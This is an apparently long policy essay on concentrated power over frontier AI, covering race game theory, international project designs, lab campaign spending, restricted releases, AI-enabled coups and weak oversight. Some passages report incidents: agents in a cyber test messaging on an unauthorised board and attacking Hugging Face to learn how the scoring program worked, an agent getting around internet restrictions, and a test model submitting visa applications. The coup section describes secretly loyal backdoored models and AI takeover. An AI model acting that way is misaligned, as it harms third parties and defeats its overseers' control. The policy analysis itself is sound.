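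A lab whose AI speeds up its own research might pull so far ahead that its rivals become irrelevant. Hadshar and Davidson suggest several ways to prevent this. Regulators could supervise how the leader trains and uses its models, or require it to offer cheap access to models close to its best. They could also make it sell rivals the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would give rivals a recent model to build on, but each sale would create another copy that thieves could steal.

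The government can also be closely involved without running a single project. It already buys fighter aircraft and rockets from competing contractors, and it could similarly sign contracts with the labs, or regulate them. The joint venture Aschenbrenner describes is close to this, since it resembles defence contracting.

### Why the reasons for racing are also reasons not to

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main premises of the case for racing to build superintelligence, which are that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. The paper argues that these premises are reasons not to race.

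If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It could steal the results and keep up, in which case the United States would gain little from racing. If American security prevented that, China might attack data centres before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways around this dilemma. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might work in secret, but they consider that impossible, as do Harris and Harris. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either country to spend time on safety.

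If those premises are true, people are also more likely to lose control of the technology. An advantage can be decisive only if capability rises so suddenly that other countries have no time to catch up. Researchers would have equally little time to learn how to control the new system, which by assumption could defeat the world's strongest armies. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and could use it to destroy the democracy that an American victory was meant to protect.

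The argument is strongest against people who firmly hold both premises. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, like electricity, can reject the argument, but then has less reason to want a crash programme. A more moderate supporter of racing might say the advantage would be large enough to matter but too small to provoke a war. Katzke and Futerman don't refute that position, because they assume a decisive advantage throughout.

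### The trust dilemma

Many supporters of a race concede that everyone would be better off without one but think that holding back is too risky for any country. That would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is so dangerous that the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.

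In the following invented example, the numbers show how good each outcome is for one country. The other country has the same preferences.

| | The other country restrains itself | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

A country that races alone gets 3, less than the 4 it gets if both hold back, because the winner might still start a war or lose control of its own system. But the worst outcome for a country is to hold back while the other races. Two outcomes are therefore stable, both countries holding back and both racing, because in either case neither country gains by changing course alone.

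A country's best choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If the other restrains itself with probability p, the expected results are

Restraint: 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

Racing: 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least two thirds. A country should therefore hold back if it is 80% sure its rival will too, but race if it is only 50% sure.

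If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoff from racing is then 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from holding back. Each country races even if it fully trusts the other, and both end up with 2 instead of 4. An agreement could work only if it changed the payoffs, for example by punishing violators.

Much therefore depends on what leaders think a lone winner would get. Katzke and Futerman give a country a payoff of 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other will. (This reads their table with the column player's payoff first in each cell. In the usual order, with the row player's first, restraint would always be best and there would be no dilemma.) They take the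 low threshold as a sign that countries could cooperate even if they could not check on each other well.

Another of their examples suggests a much higher threshold. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it thought the Chinese risk was below 10%, so it would need to be more than 90% confident in China's restraint. The example leaves out the risk of war and of tyranny at home, which would lower the threshold, but it still shows that a small amount of distrust can justify a race.

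### Whether the two sides could check

Arms control works best when inspectors can tell the banned activity from ordinary business without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman doubt that inspectors could do this for AI in general, because armies and civilians use similar systems. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because they expect a project to build it to need huge data centres that satellites could see. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices in the chips could provide further checks.

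Satellites can show that a data centre exists but not what it is used for. Anthropic, for example, uses the same pool of computing power to train models and to serve customers. Inspectors would therefore have to look inside data centres that are also used for legitimate commercial work, and perhaps military work, which would expose the secrets that governments refuse inspections to protect. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping superintelligence projects and military AI on separate sites, but that would require a separate agreement. They also acknowledge that checking would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train models with fewer chips.

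Harris and Harris reject any agreement that depends on trusting China. No national security professional they spoke to took cooperation seriously. They point out that Russia broke a treaty on medium-range missiles, and that China has refused even to discuss the growth of its nuclear arsenal. They would consider an agreement that relied on tamper-proof monitoring and remote shutdown built into chips, but in 2025 they thought this technology was still years away.

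These objections are serious, but they are also a reason to build the monitoring technology. It would be useful under almost any policy, and without it neither government could have even modest confidence in the other. The brothers themselves suggest that a national project could help develop it.

### Three ways to lose the race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that the United States could lose the race to China, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. The last risk has no precedent in earlier arms races, because missiles could not act on their own to defeat the side that built them.

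Rendall and colleagues add that governments can count an opponent's aircraft and missiles but cannot reliably measure its AI, so each side could enter a crisis believing it was stronger. A country falling behind might also hand nuclear launch decisions to a computer to react faster. But they are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that one side would attack the other's data centres to stop it from winning. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power risking war over work that looks harmless. That could change if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

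On loss of control, they cite behaviour that was not publicly known when Aschenbrenner wrote. OpenAI's agents reportedly hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in the summer of 2026, which they take as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. This weakens the assumption that the winner of a race would be able to use the superintelligence it built, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would try to take over.

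Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety work. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that the American government would choose to use the lead that way. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares enough about safety to do so.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, citing research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story of such a race came almost entirely from American companies and commentators. Harris and Harris cite a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. At market exchange rates that was about $137 billion, a third of what four American companies spent on capital projects in 2025. The plan shows that China wants to be strong in AI, but not whether it wants superintelligence.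 An American crash programme might well persuade China to pursue it.

Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, even with China, instead of merging the labs. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Similarly, the United States did not want a Soviet officer to fire a missile without permission, so during the Cold War it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, some safety research could also make AI more useful, so a government that shared it might help its rival catch up.

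### From the Baruch Plan to an Intelsat for AI

Several countries could run a single project together. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous work on atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council and it never took effect.

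The two governments disagreed mainly about who should make the first concession. The Americans did not want to disarm before they could inspect Soviet sites, and the Soviets did not want to open those sites while only the Americans had the bomb. An AI agreement would face the same problem, and it would also have to deal with models being much easier to copy than bombs. Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated the control of atomic energy.

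Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to avoid this deadlock by starting with allies. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more existing labs to do the work, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be, and ban frontier training elsewhere on their territory.

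Other countries could buy shares and join. Those that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would receive some shares, cheap access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade with the members. China would be invited to join later, and Taiwan would be left out of the founding group to make that more likely.

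The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, and a simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States would usually get its way. Decisions about the AI's goals, its deployment or the release of its parameters would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

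The requirement for two thirds of the votes may be weaker than it looks, because companies could buy shares but not vote with them. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, and could meet the requirement alone. The main limit on American power would then be the rule that at least five other founders must consent.

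The design also includes physical safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half of the data centres would be in other member countries, and every founder would have a switch that could shut down any of them. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted parameters, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. Nobody has tested such a system at this scale. An American government might refuse to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that any other founder, such as New Zealand, could shut down.

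Forethought tentatively prefers this plan to a purely American project, because the allies would demand checks on American power and could contribute money and chips. It is less sure that the plan is better than well-regulated private labs, which would leave power less concentrated and probably make faster decisions. The allies have some leverage over Washington, since the Netherlands could withhold ASML's lithography machines. But they might not use it unless they believed superintelligence was close, and by then there could be little time to negotiate.

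Starting with allies makes an agreement easier to reach but leaves out China, the main rival. A larger Western lead might persuade China to join on the terms available, or it might convince the Chinese government that the founding countries are trying to win the AI race together.

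## How control of frontier AI could turn into political and economic power

Frontier labs already decide who may use their most dangerous capabilities. Political groups backed by the labs' leaders and investors spent more than $110 million on the 2026 midterm elections. So far, neither control over access nor political spending has given a lab lasting power over a market or a government. Nobody has yet built AI systems that a small group could use to take over a state. Such systems would remove the need for other people's cooperation, an obstacle that has stopped many coups.

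### Prices, access and dependence

A better model gives a lab economic power only if customers need it, lack a good substitute and would struggle to switch. The lab could then charge more, favour some customers over others or set terms that customers can't negotiate.

Customers seem to have alternatives to any one lab. The leading labs keep overtaking one another and open-weight models follow within a year, so a lab that doubled its prices would probably lose business quickly. Limited computing capacity may be a bigger problem for customers. While chips are scarce, a rival with a good enough model may not have the capacity to take on a large new client, and a lab that can't serve everyone has to choose whom to serve first.

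Switching suppliers is also expensive because, as Marciniak points out, customers adapt their data, security processes and staff skills to one supplier. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a model and would have to spend $300,000 to move to a rival. If it plans three years ahead, its supplier can charge about $100,000 a year more than the rival before moving would save money. That 10% premium benefits the supplier but doesn't give it control over the customer. The premium could be much larger for a bank or hospital that needs a regulator's approval for each new system.

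Marciniak worries more about the rules labs set than the prices they charge. A lab's terms of service can determine what research customers may do, how long the lab keeps their data and when it may suspend an account. He calls this private governance. In his view it is most dangerous when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it reaches decisions and have no effective way to challenge them, conditions that a large lab doesn't necessarily meet.

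An AI lab could gain far more by keeping its best model to itself and competing with its customers than by selling them access. For example, if AI could do most of the work of a drug company, the lab might earn more from selling drugs, though it would still need laboratories, clinical trials and regulators' approval. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models.

The companies that build data centres also have leverage because they buy so much electricity. Marciniak notes that a few very large customers can shape a utility's investment plans while remaining free to build elsewhere. In parts of London where data centres compete for grid capacity, shortages have delayed new housing. Governments can respond, as Ohio did by introducing special tariffs that put more of the financial risk on large users. In Chile, a court required an assessment of one data centre to consider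 climate effects.

### What the campaign money bought

The AI industry's largest political groups are super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Two networks with opposing goals dominated in 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their totals after the election.

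| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

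Other counts differ because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few individuals gave political groups over $180 million before the election, though the groups may not have spent all of it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Either figure may not include all the money for state elections. Meta alone announced $65 million for two groups active in state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

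This money becomes political power only if it changes who wins or how the winners vote. Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence that it changed who won, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. The crypto industry's main network used the same strategy. White calculates that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

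The most expensive AI contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The networks then became more cautious. In late October, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

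The money may have had more effect in less prominent contests. A candidate who lost a Republican primary in Montana told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026) that he could not compete with $877,000 of advertising from a group backed by Brockman. But he lost by 30 points, so he might have lost anyway.

Helping a candidate win an election doesn't guarantee their support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. By election day, two-thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

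Blocking a law takes less influence than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But the law his side wants most, a federal ban on state AI rules, also needs 60 votes, and the industry has repeatedly failed to get it through Congress. The difficulty of passing federal laws therefore helps the labs avoid new federal rules, but also makes it harder for them to override state rules.

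The labs spend much less on lobbying than their allies spend on campaigns. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported $2.22 million in lobbying spending and Anthropic $3.53 million (Fakti.bg, *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*). In the third quarter, OpenAI spent $1.53 million and Anthropic $2.11 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Anthropic's nine-month total of $5.64 million is about 17 cents for every $1,000 of its revenue. Meta spent more than Anthropic's nine-month total in the third quarter alone (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly as much as in earlier years (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*).

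The leading labs disagree about AI regulation. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic supports state laws like those of New York and California. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear to obtain rules that suit itself (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). Strict rules could favour a lab that can afford to comply, but a lab's motive for supporting rules doesn't determine whether they are good. OpenAI would also benefit from the lighter rules it prefers.

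Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, spent far more than either network. His $445 million made him the election's largest donor, but he didn't spend it mainly on AI policy. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that $205 million of it went to a losing Senate campaign in Texas.

### Governments that depend on a few suppliers

A government that relies on private AI for its defence or administration gives its suppliers a chance to set conditions. a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer moment* illustrates this with a parable in which a private company, McBombalds, has built the atomic bomb. Its chief, Oppenheimer, calls to say that he and the board are uncomfortable with using it on Japanese cities, and that the government can have only conditional access. The parable is meant to make such conditions look absurd. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind it, has an interest in how the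 public sees the labs, since it holds a large stake in OpenAI and its founders finance Leading the Future.

The parable assumes that only one company has the bomb. If one frontier lab refuses a government, the government can go to another, unless the labs refuse together or the first lab's model is much better. It may also be able to force the lab to supply its model, as the Defense Department threatened to do with Anthropic. But an order to supply an existing product is easier to enforce than an order to invent a new one, because invention requires the willing work of researchers who could resign.

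According to Fakti.bg, the US government has already used export controls to stop Anthropic from supplying its Fable model to others because of cybersecurity concerns. A lab can refuse a government contract, but it has no similar power to stop the government from dealing with others.

### Deciding who may use a dangerous model

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Other customers received a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

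In both cases the company made the decision. OpenAI publishes the framework, so its criterion was partly public, but a danger level doesn't determine which applicants deserve access. A rejected applicant can ask the lab to reconsider or try a rival's model, but no American licensing authority hears appeals.

A lab's choice of who gets early access to a model matters because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. A bank with access can repair its systems before criminals get a similar tool, while a small hospital without access has to wait for its software suppliers to fix the flaws. A lab that wants to move quickly has good reason to start with large, well-known organisations, which already have the best security teams. Even a cautious policy of limiting access may therefore widen the gap between them and everyone else.

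Restricted releases partly meet Marciniak's test for dangerous private governance. The capability can be important to people's security, applicants may not know why a lab refused them, and nobody independent reviews the refusal. But the first lab is hard to replace only until other developers reach the same level. If that takes only months, the lab's control over access is brief, which limits its power but also means defenders have to use that time well.

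The Fable case shows that the state can make the final decision. Its intervention may have been wise, but it doesn't solve the problem of appeal, because officials also had to judge a capability that outsiders could not easily examine.

### A lab chief and a president

Gibbons compares a lab chief to a president who alone can order a nuclear attack, which suggests that neither should decide alone. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons, as some other nuclear-armed countries already do. A lab could likewise require several people to agree before it releases a model above a certain danger level.

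The analogy between a lab chief and a president with nuclear weapons is weaker when it comes to what they control, because a lab chief releases a tool for others to use. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. Withholding a model may also achieve less than deciding not to launch missiles, because a competitor may soon release a similar model.

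The president and a lab chief also get their authority from different sources. Voters elect the president, and officers have a legal duty to carry out the president's lawful orders. A lab chief answers to a board and investors and can't command anyone outside the company. The president can restrict a lab's exports, while a lab chief has no legal power over the president. The comparison works best as a warning about one person making a decision that others can't reverse, though even a nuclear launch needs crews to carry it out.

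### Taking power with AI

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Someone who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

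In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a check on coups. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need to persuade people to take part. Such a coup might be led by a head of state and a few allies, by military officers, or by the executives of a lab.

The AI replacements would also have to obey the group. A head of state could openly insist that military AI follow his orders, even illegal ones. Someone inside a lab could secretly train a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. Since labs use their models to help build the next ones, the model might pass this loyalty on to its successors. Using more copies of a loyal model would also be less risky than recruiting more people, who might change their minds or talk to journalists.

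Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that a few insiders could have exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's. The insiders could run many thousands of copies to plan, hack and persuade on their behalf. Courts, journalists and rival politicians would have only weaker systems to help them detect the plot.

The evidence for these conditions varies. AI agents do a growing share of the labs' own research, so they can already replace some skilled work. No army has replaced its soldiers, though, and doing so would take robots or drones as well as better software. A coup might need far fewer of these machines than a war, because the plotters would only have to hold the capital and a few key sites until their opponents gave up. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since labs use models internally before releasing them.

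Obedience is the least certain condition. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation, and plotters couldn't rely on such agents to obey them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system, one with goals of its own, would have an easy opportunity to take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but not one who wrongly believed that the systems were under control.

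Employees can still restrain the heads of the labs. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff protested the campaign against Bores. He could ignore voters in New York more easily than the people who build his company's models. If AI agents took over most of the work of building models, the staff would lose much of their leverage just as the executives gained a more powerful technology.

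### How a short lead could become a long one

Exclusive access would matter much more if the first developer were far ahead of everyone else. The leading developers are currently close together, but AI that speeds up AI research could let one of them pull ahead.

Suppose a lab builds a model that makes its research ten times as fast, and its nearest rival will reach the same point four months later. During those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it would once have made in

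4 × 10 = 40 months

When the rival reaches the same point, its research also becomes ten times as fast. It is still only four months behind by the calendar, but the capability gap is ten times as large as before. If the leader's research kept accelerating, the gap would grow further. With a twofold speed-up, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic's recent progress, the gap would equal eight months of progress at the old pace.

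The calculation leaves out much of what helps rivals. They can hire the leader's staff, copy published methods, train on its models' answers or steal the model. Anthropic's rivals also have their own AI agents, so they would not keep working at the old pace for four months. Progress might also slow once the easy improvements had run out, and then a rival would need only those four months to catch up.

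Physical limits would also slow the leader. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and having more ideas won't make a lab's suppliers build factories ten times as fast. A model might design a better robot in a day, but someone still has to mine the metal, make the parts and find out why the first version breaks. The leader's advantage would therefore grow faster in software than in anything that requires construction.

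Governments still have armies and police. A lab's data centres are on some country's territory and depend on its electricity, so the state can cut the power or arrest the managers. But officials would have to recognise the danger in time, and a government that wanted to use the lab's AI for its own purposes might prefer to cooperate with the lab.

### The first project as a de facto world government

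Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) extends the argument about a runaway lead to a case where the first project to build AGI succeeds in making it do as instructed. The project's governing board would then, by default, decide what the AGI obeys. If the AGI rapidly improved itself into superintelligence, the board would control something far more capable than anything its opponents had.

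Forethought suggests that such a project might automate almost the entire economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It would then be a world government in practice, although nobody had voted for one or perhaps even planned it. The project itself would decide whether to give power back, for instance by publishing the model's parameters.

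How far this goes depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. Forethought calls a sudden acceleration "fairly likely" and says a very fast, lasting and concentrated acceleration can't be ruled out. That possibility justifies planning but isn't evidence that the outcome is likely. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and holds its recommendations only weakly. It also mentions a simpler alternative, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors catch up and existing governments adapt.

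Forethought argues that a private company is less likely to become a world government than a state or international project, because the company's own government has much greater force and can monitor it and take it over. A state project has no government above it, but foreign governments could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the model. An international project that included the whole chip supply chain would face even less outside pressure.

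Forethought nevertheless recommends that the first project be international and led by governments, because a company's rules were never designed for political power. A company's AGI might end up serving its chief executive, whereas several democratic governments could check one another. But by Forethought's own reasoning, the rest of the world would find this project the hardest to stop. The recommendation therefore makes a world government more likely, though it reduces the danger that one person would control it.

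Forethought's case for including only democracies is less convincing. It says that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This treats every tenfold increase in the number of people represented as an equal gain in diversity of views, which makes leaving out more than seven billion people seem a small loss. Those people might reasonably disagree. Forethought argues more convincingly that the United States is unlikely to give up so much power to a global democracy, and that pressing for one could lead it to act alone.

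Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes in advance. Advanced technology might allow a country to increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and one vote per person would then give control to whichever country grew fastest.

### The safety case for few developers

The strongest reason to accept some concentration is that a few developers can agree on precautions more easily than many. Two labs form one pair of rivals who must trust each other, five form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. For example, in September 2026 the White House got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to accept the same voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audits.

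With fewer developers, a dangerous capability is also less likely to spread by mistake. Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance per year of releasing something it should have held back. The chance of at least one such release in a year is about 23% with five developers (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 64% with twenty. An open-weight release can't be recalled. The restricted releases of Mythos Preview and Astra are possible only while few other developers can offer the same capabilities.

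Competition can push labs to cut corners even when there are only a few of them, and they may all make the same mistake. Cooperation also raises legal difficulties, which is why OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information. Capabilities that a lab withholds from the public remain available to its insiders, the people Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about.

Limiting who can build or copy the most dangerous models doesn't require limiting who can inspect them. A few labs could keep the parameters secure while giving courts, legislators, independent testers and competing organisations access to systems good enough to check what the labs and the government are doing. This would preserve much of the safety benefit and make it harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model. It would also slow some releases and give secrets more places to leak from, so its value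 depends on how carefully the labs and the state choose the inspectors.

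## Who can oversee a few private labs

No federal agency in the United States has general power to stop a frontier lab from training or releasing a dangerous model. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire safety auditors by the end of 2026, the European Commission can fine developers that break its rules, and several American states have passed their own laws. But officials still get most of their information about the models from the companies that build them.

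### What Congress knew about the bomb

State ownership did not give Congress control of the Manhattan Project. The War Department hid the money inside larger Army budget items, so most members voted to fund the bomb without knowing it. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in war contracts, asked about a huge site in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry. He received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president.

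After the war, Congress first considered a bill that would have allowed military officers to run much of the atomic programme. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead set up a commission of five civilians, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The government kept ownership of fissile material, and information about bombs became secret by default. The Act also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". By contrast, congressional leaders during the war had known only what the Army chose to tell them.

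The public still had little say. In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, after a mostly secret debate in which the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, had opposed a crash programme. The commission also had the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics complained for years that promotion came first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

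### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It ran about 1,200 agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, which later reviewed the incident, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

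| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish reports |

The victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI was best placed to stop the agents, but it took a week after the attack ended to work out what they had done. The public waited more than six weeks for a full account. METR could write an independent one because OpenAI gave it access.

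Existing law is poorly suited to such a case. The federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The victim could sue for damages, but only after the harm was done.

An inspector at OpenAI might not have noticed the attack any sooner, since the company's own staff had the same records and missed it. Inspection would have helped more after 20 July, because an inspector with a legal duty to the public could have reported the cause immediately and, if given the power, ordered a halt to similar tests.

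On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models. The response was much faster than in July, but the company again decided for itself what to stop and for how long.

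### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four commitments. The companies will monitor their models during training and deployment, partly to prevent hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor will also assess it, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports.

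None of these commitments is binding, and the signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to turn them into law. President Biden also obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023. The new accord adds outside auditors, but each company chooses its own, and the findings go to the company's directors. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out, so a board committee may be a weak check on a determined chief executive.

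Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply public standards, and a federal oversight board inspects their work and can bar them from the profession. AI auditors have no such system yet, though Crowell & Moring note that California passed laws this autumn creating a process to validate them.

Officials met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines will make it easier to see which companies have kept their promises, but the White House statement, as Reuters reports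 it, includes no penalty for missing a deadline.

The accord's defenders value its speed. Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, argues in Townhall that it is better than years of rulemaking by slow agencies. The accord came only 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Thayer wants a second accord in which labs would use at least 75% of their computing power to serve customers, and he thinks evaluators "already embedded" under the first could check compliance. But in December the companies were still promising to hire auditors. Anthropic also runs its computing as a shared pool, so an auditor would need detailed internal records to separate research from customer service.

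### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its name follows an executive order requiring federal officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

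The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it 1 February.

At the October meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to a White House account, members did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

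Such a system would have helped only partly in July. OpenAI could have told officials on 20 July what it had found, but it could not have reported an attack it had not yet connected to its own agents. The Force's power comes mostly from its members' other roles. For example, the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and the Pentagon can stop buying from them.

The Force also has a conflict like the one that weakened the Atomic Energy Commission. Trump wants it to keep the United States ahead in AI, but its report must cover the technology's risks. Its members could conclude that a model was dangerous and still hesitate to delay it for fear of losing the lead.

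### Binding law in Europe and the states

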